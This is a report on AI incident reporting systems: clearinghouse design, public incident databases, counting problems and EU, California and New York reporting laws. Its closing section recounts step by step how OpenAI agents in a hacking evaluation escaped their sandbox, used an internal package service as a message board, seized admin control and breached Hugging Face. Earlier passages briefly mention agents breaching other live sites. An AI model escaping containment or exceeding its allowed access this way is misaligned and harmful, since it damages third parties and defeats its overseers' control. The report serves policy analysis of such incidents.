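# AI Incident Reporting Clearinghouses: Reporting Routes, Delays and National Capacity

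## The parts of an incident reporting system

An AI incident clearinghouse collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems, checks and compares them, and sends what it learns to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such reporting systems for decades. AI has only public databases, which volunteers and software fill mostly from news stories, and a few recent laws that require certain companies to notify certain authorities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, write that AI governance lacks both the institutions for consistent reporting and the methods for interpreting the reports.

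Definitions of an AI incident vary. In policy writing, the term usually means an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many others borrow, counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some definitions, including that of the volunteer-fed AI Incident Database, count near misses as incidents, and statutes draw the line differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between the two as an unsolved problem. American policy papers such as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also use the term "adverse event reporting" for much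 the same kind of system.

An international clearinghouse may deal with each country through a national focal point, the one office that country designates to receive domestic reports and pass them to an international body.

### One report, six steps

In an invented case, a hospital in Portugal uses an AI assistant to renew repeat prescriptions. A Dutch firm sells the assistant, which runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer. The assistant misreads a note pausing a patient's blood thinner as an order to renew it at double the dose. The patient bleeds and spends a week in intensive care. Nine days earlier, a pharmacist had caught the same error in another patient's prescription before handing over the pills. The bleed is an incident, and the earlier error is a near miss.

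Someone first has to detect the problem by noticing the harm and connecting it to the software. A doctor could easily attribute the bleeding to the patient's age. AI providers run automated monitors, some screening exchanges as they happen and others searching logs afterwards, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Detection is also difficult in hospitals. ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The survey was small, but most respondents had jobs that require them to know about such errors.

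The hospital's risk manager must then decide whether to tell anyone outside, which depends partly on whether the law requires it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) breaks a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for not reporting. Of the study's 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 were provisions that impose or recommend some kind of report, and 78 confirmed that no such provision existed. The decision also depends on how much the manager fears the consequences of reporting. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of reporting in older industries, Wei and Heim (2026) say that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as their main reasons for not reporting.

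If she decides to report, the next part is transmission, and her first letter will probably go to the Dutch firm. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The Dutch firm might pass the complaint to the American developer, or it might patch its own product and tell no one. The hospital could also write to a focal point in Lisbon, which would choose whether to forward the report, or it could write straight to the clearinghouse. This last route, with no national office in between, is called direct reporting. Every handover takes time and gives someone a chance to drop the report.

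Clearinghouse staff verify the report. They check whether the event happened, whether the AI system contributed to it, and whether the Dutch firm has already reported the same case under another description. For that they want logs, the instructions given to the assistant, and a record of who approved what. Reporting forms differ in how much of this reporters must provide at the start. As Sidhu and colleagues describe them, the European Commission's templates initially cover only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave root causes to a final report, while the OECD's framework includes detailed causal categories from the outset. A hospital can fill in the Commission's version within days. The clearinghouse would learn more from the OECD's version, but only if someone at the hospital knew the answers.

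The fifth step is to compare the bleeding patient's case with others, because a single case reveals little. If a clinic in Brazil has reported a similar error from another vendor's product built on the same American model, suspicion shifts from the Dutch firm to the model. Staff can make that match only if both reports describe what happened in compatible terms. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and left analysts with data points they could not compare. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report, how widely the system is used, and how often it does harm per use. For example, twice as many reports about the prescription assistant may only mean that twice as many hospitals bought it.

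The last part of the system is sharing what was learned. The clearinghouse warns other hospitals, the Dutch firm adds a check on paused drugs, and the developer tests its next model for the same confusion. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network is a working example of such a system. It has taken reports on medical devices since 1972 and opened a pathway for AI errors in August 2026. ECRI says its experts triage and investigate every submission, tell the submitter what they found, and send hazard reports to manufacturers, care providers and regulators. No system this complete exists for the most advanced AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety across the industry.

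Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then it must be picked up by the database and meet the database's definition. Because the losses multiply, only about 26 in 100 harms would survive all six filters if each filter let through four in five. In practice, some harms pass more easily than others. A drug error in a hospital that keeps records is far more likely to reach the database than harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly marks down certain postcodes.

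### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

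In the brief, information sharing is continuous. Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings with one another, usually before anything has gone wrong, so that everyone learns. Incident reporting begins after an event meets set criteria. It has a deadline and runs one way, typically from a company to a regulator or other authority that wants oversight. Incident response happens in real time once someone has identified the problem. The affected company's technical, legal and security teams lead it, outsiders may help, and information goes to whoever needs it to contain the damage. In the Portuguese hospital case, switching the assistant off that night is response, the risk manager's letter is reporting, and a call from the Dutch firm to its competitors would be sharing.

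A clearinghouse combines more than one of these. It receives reports, each sent from one party to one recipient, and sends out lessons, either to a trusted group or to the public. This combination creates a difficulty, because the Forum warns that a company will hold back information if joining a sharing scheme exposes it to reporting duties. The brief also warns that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond to them.

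The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious incidents in minor reports. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from the firms that would have to file the reports. But Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which under 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. If AI is like medicine in this respect, a system that collects only reports of harm misses most of the evidence. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but need not be, and that safety researchers agree nobody should suffer for reporting their own near miss.

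### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim give the most complete account of the choices a designer of a reporting system has to make. They began with 22 safety-critical industries and kept nine in which reporting was publicly documented, involved at least two kinds of reporter and did not exist mainly for emergencies: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They dropped the other 13, including shipping. They then listed recurring features from the literature on the nine and refined the list into seven dimensions that could describe any reporting system.

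| Dimension | Options | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Warn other hospitals, or make someone answer for the bleed |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The pharmacist, the hospital or the vendor writes; a regulator or a clearinghouse reads |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety, since the software injured a person |
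| Whether harm has occurred | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | The model's flaw; the flawed model at work in a hospital; the pharmacist's catch; the bleed |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | The risk manager may report, or must |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Every reader knows her name, a few trusted people do, or only she does |
| Action after the report | Sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | A warning to pharmacists, a public notice, an inspection, a fine |

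Wei and Heim checked 30 articles from the AI literature against their framework and found that only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not mention anonymity, 18 did not say whether reporting would be mandatory, and 13 did not specify who would send the reports, who would receive them, or both. Wei and Heim drew mostly on American cases for the framework, and they did not assess whether incident reporting is worthwhile compared with other ways of governing AI.

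They found that regulators usually run the mandatory channels. Regulators also take complaints from the public, which can improve product safety, especially where the regulator has power to act on them. Agencies without regulatory power tend to run the channels meant for learning, because they cannot punish the people who report to them. They also have less reason to avoid reports of problems than a regulator, which may prefer not to solicit reports that reflect badly on its own oversight.

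The standard example of a reporting system with a neutral operator is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US aviation regulator chose NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it, and the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US rail regulator copied the design and also chose NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. A neutral operator seems to help little unless the industry is already willing to participate. Wei and Heim doubt that AI resembles aviation in this respect, because developers compete hard and guard technical details, the unions that help run some aviation programmes barely exist in AI, and AI harms cut across many sectors.

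### Learning against accountability

Policy goal comes first in the table because it constrains most of the other choices. A learning system is meant to prevent future harm by getting people to change products and habits. An accountability system uses penalties or ordered corrections to hold someone responsible for harm that has already happened and to deter others.

The pharmacist might report that she had been approving the assistant's renewals without reading them because there were two hundred a day. That would be the most useful sentence in the file for learning from the incident, but it would also be evidence against her or her employer, and she will leave it out if she expects it to be used that way. Voluntary, confidential reports that include near misses and go to someone who cannot issue fines are therefore better for learning. For accountability, it is better to require reports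 of actual harm, with names attached, and send them to someone who can issue fines. The two aims also conflict over anonymity, which reassures the reporter but can make a follow-up investigation impossible.

The evidence for and against protecting reporters from legal consequences comes from outside AI. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not demand the reports, though what they say may not match what they would do. Firms that fear lawsuits may also deliberately record less. But the threat of consequences does some good. Another study they cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

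Wei and Heim conclude that systems with both goals are rare in practice and that a government wanting both may need to build separate ones. CSET similarly recommends a federated framework that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with a new agency to investigate incidents. European aviation is a partial counterexample. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, cites EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with "just culture" (non-punitive treatment of the reporter) and requires identifying details to be removed. Authorities can evidently require reports without punishing the people who make them, though they give up some of what they could have done with the reports.

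### Route, speed and capacity

Whatever its goal, a clearinghouse faces three practical questions, the first of which is what route a report should take. The United States was still working on its answer in autumn 2026. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A White House task force then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for AI developers to flag incidents to federal officials (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A channel for developers will miss some incidents, such as those involving models on machines that no developer monitors. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting as well, and cite a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models on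 local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm.

Incident reports can come too late or too early. The visa applications were submitted in May and August, but the public didn't find out until October. On the other hand, the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports.

A reporting system also needs the capacity to handle the reports it receives. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring AI risks, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other 18, a hospital trying to report an incident might find no office to receive the report, or an office with no staff to read it.

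## Public incident databases and what they miss

Three public databases collect AI incidents from news coverage and submissions: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. A fourth project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, labels the AI Incident Database's records rather than collecting its own. All four depend on information that someone has already made public.

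### Hand editing at the AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Its editors define an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. They record what public sources claim without judging whether it is true.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how an event is added to the database. The process starts with a "report", meaning a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An editor checks whether the document describes a specific event, whether someone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editor also searches for an existing record of the event. If there is none, the event gets a number,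 a date, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system.

The rule on near harm usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stopped. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. In the hospital case, the pharmacist's catch would qualify if it became public, but an automatic dose limit that blocked the same prescription would not. Editors also normally leave out wrong answers that nobody relied on, errors that stay inside testing, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited.

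The database is growing faster. The quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026). The incident numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026, and Atherton listed 148 for May to July. By 19 September, the numbering on the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached incident 1697 and report 7977.

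Part of that rise came from one editor's search of the Kosovo press. After seeing reports of fake election videos there, Atherton worked back through older local coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Editors also keep adding old events, so the totals for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data notes. A chart drawn today will tend to understate the most recent years.

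### Automated collection at the OECD

The OECD automates nearly all of this work. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day relate to AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.

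The models then classify each article in the cluster separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles describe only potential harm, the event is labelled a hazard rather than an incident. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles, which the software picks from outlets that rank highly in their own countries.

The software behind the OECD's monitor adds new articles to an existing entry for four days after an event. The OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. Lawsuits, inquiries and new laws usually come well after that. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. The monitor lists an incident dated 10 November for this breach, prompted by news that the prime minister was setting up an AI regulator in response. Editors at the AI Incident Database would add that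 news to the June event as another report.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries on 10 November 2026, up from about 17,991 when its newest entry was dated 29 September. That is an increase of roughly 22 entries a day. The methodology page gives two averages, 10 a day and 30 a day. The OECD added more than half as many entries in those six weeks as the AI Incident Database has numbered in its history.

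Much of the difference comes from what the OECD's models include. They labelled Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs an incident. The items they labelled hazards include a German official's forecast of 800,000 job losses over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to exclude forecasts. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, so an entry in its monitor is best read as evidence of press coverage.

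### Why labels can differ and definitions cannot

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that has become public and has caused or could cause harm. The definition therefore excludes harms that stay secret.

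Applying the three definitions to the same four events gives different results:

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient bleeds after the AI doubles a dose | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public |
| A pharmacist catches the same error in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Arguable, since nothing was disrupted or lost |
| A built-in dose limit blocks the error | Usually excluded | Hazard | Probably excluded |
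| An official forecasts job losses from AI | Excluded | Hazard | Excluded, since there is no sudden event |

The incident count would be two in the AI Incident Database, one in the OECD's database, and one or two in AIAAIC. Including hazards would raise the OECD total to four. No later correction can make these totals comparable, because each database lacks records that another holds. Legal definitions of an incident are narrower still.

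Taxonomies, the sets of categories used to label incidents already in a database, cause much less trouble. The AI Incident Database hosts several. Goals, Methods, and Failures covers what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. Another, from CSET, covers the harm and distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm. The bleeding patient's record could carry labels from both without contradiction, because they describe different aspects of the event. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that a repository can use several taxonomies at once, but that clashing definitions cause real problems, especially where a definition fixes someone's legal obligations. Researchers who dislike the existing labels can also apply new ones to the same records.

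The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. It began as a proof of concept that Mylius presented in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) while he was a fellow at GovAI. The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. The labels cover the type of risk, the cause, the severity of harm and the risk tier under the EU's AI Act.

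MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the reliability of incident labels on 10 incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified the incidents independently, then discussed their answers. The team compared eight language models with the answers the reviewers agreed on after discussion. The reviewers had often disagreed at first, scoring 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk tier, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the eight models scored below zero on the risk tier.

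After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on all five classifications. But the team had tuned the instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for the other 1,590. The two trained human readers also had low agreement on severity, so a chart of "severe" incidents depends heavily on who or what did the rating.

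### Grouping reports into incidents

The AI Incident Database has between four and five reports for every incident, so counting reports would mostly measure press interest. To count incidents instead, someone has to decide which reports describe the same event, which can be difficult even in simple cases. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, one headline reported that 54 workers were treated and another that 24 were sent to hospital.

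Editors match reports to incidents by hand. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports and 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the database. Their program turns the text of each report and incident into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then scores each incident by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the report's, which is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as they diverge. The program ranks all the incidents by this score so that an editor can look at the top few.

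The researchers trained the models on three quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports. The best model ranked the right incident in its top three 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. Using titles alone, it did so 77.2% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers added the training data in date-ordered batches, and top-three accuracy ended at 95.3%.

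These are good results for a narrower task than the one editors face. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already on the list, so the program never had to recognise a new event. Russo and colleagues also did not test it in live editing. Similar wording can also make separate incidents look like one. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, and two days later a Coco delivery robot crashed into another. The articles must read much alike, but a clearinghouse would want to know that these were two incidents involving different companies' machines.

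The OECD's software tries to recognise new events by finding the ten existing summaries closest to each new one and using a language model to judge whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the software creates a new entry. The OECD's methodology page gives no error rate for this step.

### A common reporting form

Incident reports would be easier to match and compare if reporters everywhere filled in the same fields. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a common form on behalf of the OECD. They wanted countries to agree on it before building their own reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly. They started from 88 possible criteria in four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. Their final list has 29 criteria, ten chosen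 because they appeared in at least three of the four sources and 19 because they filled gaps.

Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

Optional fields include the date, the country, the system's name and version, the organisation behind it, the number of people affected, how autonomously the system was acting, and the steps to reproduce the failure.

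A short mandatory list makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a patient will not know which model a hospital's software runs on. But a complete report under this framework can omit the date, the country and the name of the system, which are the facts an editor would most want for spotting duplicates. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting national authorities make more fields mandatory.

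The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, approved the framework in December 2024. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it but name none that has adopted it. The OECD's own documents mention no user except the OECD, which tags entries in its monitor with criteria from the framework. Perset and colleagues expected the public submission process to serve as the framework's real-world test, but that process is still under development, according to the OECD's methodology page.

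### Counts without a denominator

Even a perfect form would only improve the count of harms. To know whether AI is becoming more dangerous, one also needs to know how much people use it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The relationship is simple:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

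Suppose a database receives 100 reports about a kind of AI system in a year when people use it 10 million times. The next year it receives 200 reports, while use triples to 30 million. Reports per million uses fell by a third, from 10 to about 6.7, even though the headline will be that incidents doubled. If people reported the same share of harms in both years, the systems caused less harm per use in the second.

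The share of harms that get reported may have changed. Suppose journalists lost interest in such stories, and the share fell from 10% to 5%. Then the 100 reports would represent 1,000 harms and the 200 reports would represent 4,000, and harms per million uses would have risen from 100 to 133. Because the same report counts are consistent with either trend, the database alone can't be used to tell whether the technology is getting safer or more dangerous.

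Driverless cars are the exception. American companies must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and vehicle data show how far the cars have driven, so the regulator can calculate crash rates and compare companies. If crashes double while miles triple, for example, the crash rate has fallen by a third. Hiring software is more typical. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers and vendors do not have to disclose it.

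In medicine, it isn't clear what AI-related injuries should be counted against. Suppose that in one month a hospital links four injuries to AI. Its AI systems produced 400,000 outputs, doctors were shown an AI recommendation for 20,000 decisions, and 8,000 patient visits involved AI in some way. The injury rate is one per 100,000 outputs, one per 5,000 decisions or one per 2,000 visits. Santoro thinks hospitals could calculate the rate per decision if they logged each decision that AI informed. He adds that even an accurate rate would not show that AI caused the injuries, which would require a comparison with care given without it.

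The OECD says on its monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. A quarter with many product launches and stock offerings would lower the percentage even if AI were no safer.

### Whose incidents reach the news

The share of harms that get reported also varies from place to place. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to underrepresent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations, and harms that look like ordinary administration. They know the material well, but they give no figures to support these expectations.

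The Kosovo search comes close to an experiment, since its 15 incidents entered the database because one editor decided to look for them. Local journalists had already covered them, but the stories had drawn little or no attention outside the country, which has fewer than two million people. Nobody knows how many other countries would yield 15 incidents if someone searched as hard, but Kosovo seems unlikely to be unusual.

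Automated collection probably helps databases include incidents reported in languages other than English. Of the 17 entries at the top of the OECD's monitor on 10 November 2026, only three were from the United States, and others came from Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria, India and South Korea. None came from Africa or Latin America. Seventeen entries are far too few to measure a bias, but software that relies on news reports cannot find harms that no newsroom covers.

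Incident databases also overrepresent failures that institutions make public. From May to July 2026, Atherton classified 19 incidents as failures in legal, policy, press and other formal records, many of them court filings with invented citations, and only five as employment, pricing and other economic harms. Judges publish their orders when they sanction a lawyer, but a rejected job applicant usually gets a form letter and may never learn that software read the application.

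### What stays out of the record

Public databases are good at showing that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory and in more than one organisation. Within a single quarter, the AI Incident Database recorded invented or apparently invented references in filings from several law firms, in a KPMG report and in a South African government white paper. An official deciding whether to check citations can learn from these records without knowing how common such errors are. The attached documents also preserve what companies, courts and regulators did afterwards. The databases cannot support a claim that one country, company or year was safer than another. Atherton and McGregor point out that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents.

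Atherton told TIME in January 2026 that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Journalists never hear about some incidents. For example, a hospital may settle with a patient in confidence, or a bank may quietly withdraw a faulty model. A database built from news reports could not have included the visa applications by Anthropic's model until the company disclosed them.

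The AI Incident Database's rules would exclude most failures during internal testing even if they became public. MIT classes only 2% of the database's incidents as occurring before deployment. The rules make sense for an archive of harm, because developers provoke failures in testing on purpose and records of them would soon outnumber all others. But the rules also exclude cases in which a developer's own monitor stops a model partway through something dangerous. These may be the most useful near misses for other developers, and only the company that ran the test can report them.

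Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, suggests adding a mandatory repository under federal oversight and a reporting channel that removes names. The repository would bring in first-hand reports that investigators could check, and the channel might persuade engineers to describe failures they would otherwise keep to themselves.

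## Legal triggers for reporting AI incidents

Public databases depend on what people choose to publish, but a law can make a company report a failure that outsiders would not otherwise hear about. The law's reporting trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. Wei and Heim noted that, as of July 2025, only the European Union and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's rules mainly concern unlawful content, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. California and New York have since passed laws aimed at the most capable models.

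### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties that use the same definition of a "serious incident", which excludes near misses. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

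Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, credit scoring and some medical products. They must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, the offices that police product safety (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since deferred its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has to file an Article 73 report yet.

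The other duty, Article 55, is already in force and covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) keeps it separate from Article 73. Providers must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

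The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also promise to monitor the news, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and to give users and other companies a way to report them.

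### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and it requires them to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
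- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

An incident counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Before passing the bill, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

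Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Mayer Brown (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. The largest developers must also send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries cover possible risks, so they don't replace reports of actual incidents.

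New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to critical harm, such as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, but the final one adopts California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul announced a 72-hour deadline when she signed the act in December 2025. A new state office, DIGIT, will monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang object that the act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them, which they say poorly predicts what an AI agent can do once it has tools and freedom to act.

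| Law | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (deferred) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | National market surveillance authority |
| | Death | 10 days | Same |
| | Other serious incident | 15 days | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
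| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or other appropriate authority |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT |

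The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, though some sectors have their own rules, such as those on driverless-car crashes. After the summer's incidents, the San Francisco news site Mission Local pointed out that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. If a federal reporting standard is created, California may accept it in place of its own, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

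In the Portuguese hospital case, the patient's bleed was serious harm to health. If the prescription assistant counted as high-risk, the Dutch firm would have 15 days to report it once Article 73 applies. The American developer might already have to report to the AI Office, if its model is in the systemic-risk category and someone traces the error to that model. California would probably not require a report, because a model that misreads a note has not escaped its developer's control. None of these laws requires anyone to report the error that the pharmacist caught.

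### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of these triggers because the agents compromised another company's systems without physically hurting anyone. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking ability internally at the time and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment with no direct internet access.

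According to OpenAI's technical report, signs of trouble had appeared two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent with a task it could not complete offline tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking other agents for a file. More agents found the notes and added their own until the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

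On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The package service crashed on 4 July, and investigators found the next day that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the message board mattered.

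Agents found another way out on 8 July and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials they had found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code inside its production infrastructure and download four private code repositories. By the end, about 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack.

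Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials, among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, only after a new alert on 19 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

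### Why California required no report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident clearly did not apply, because nobody had died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

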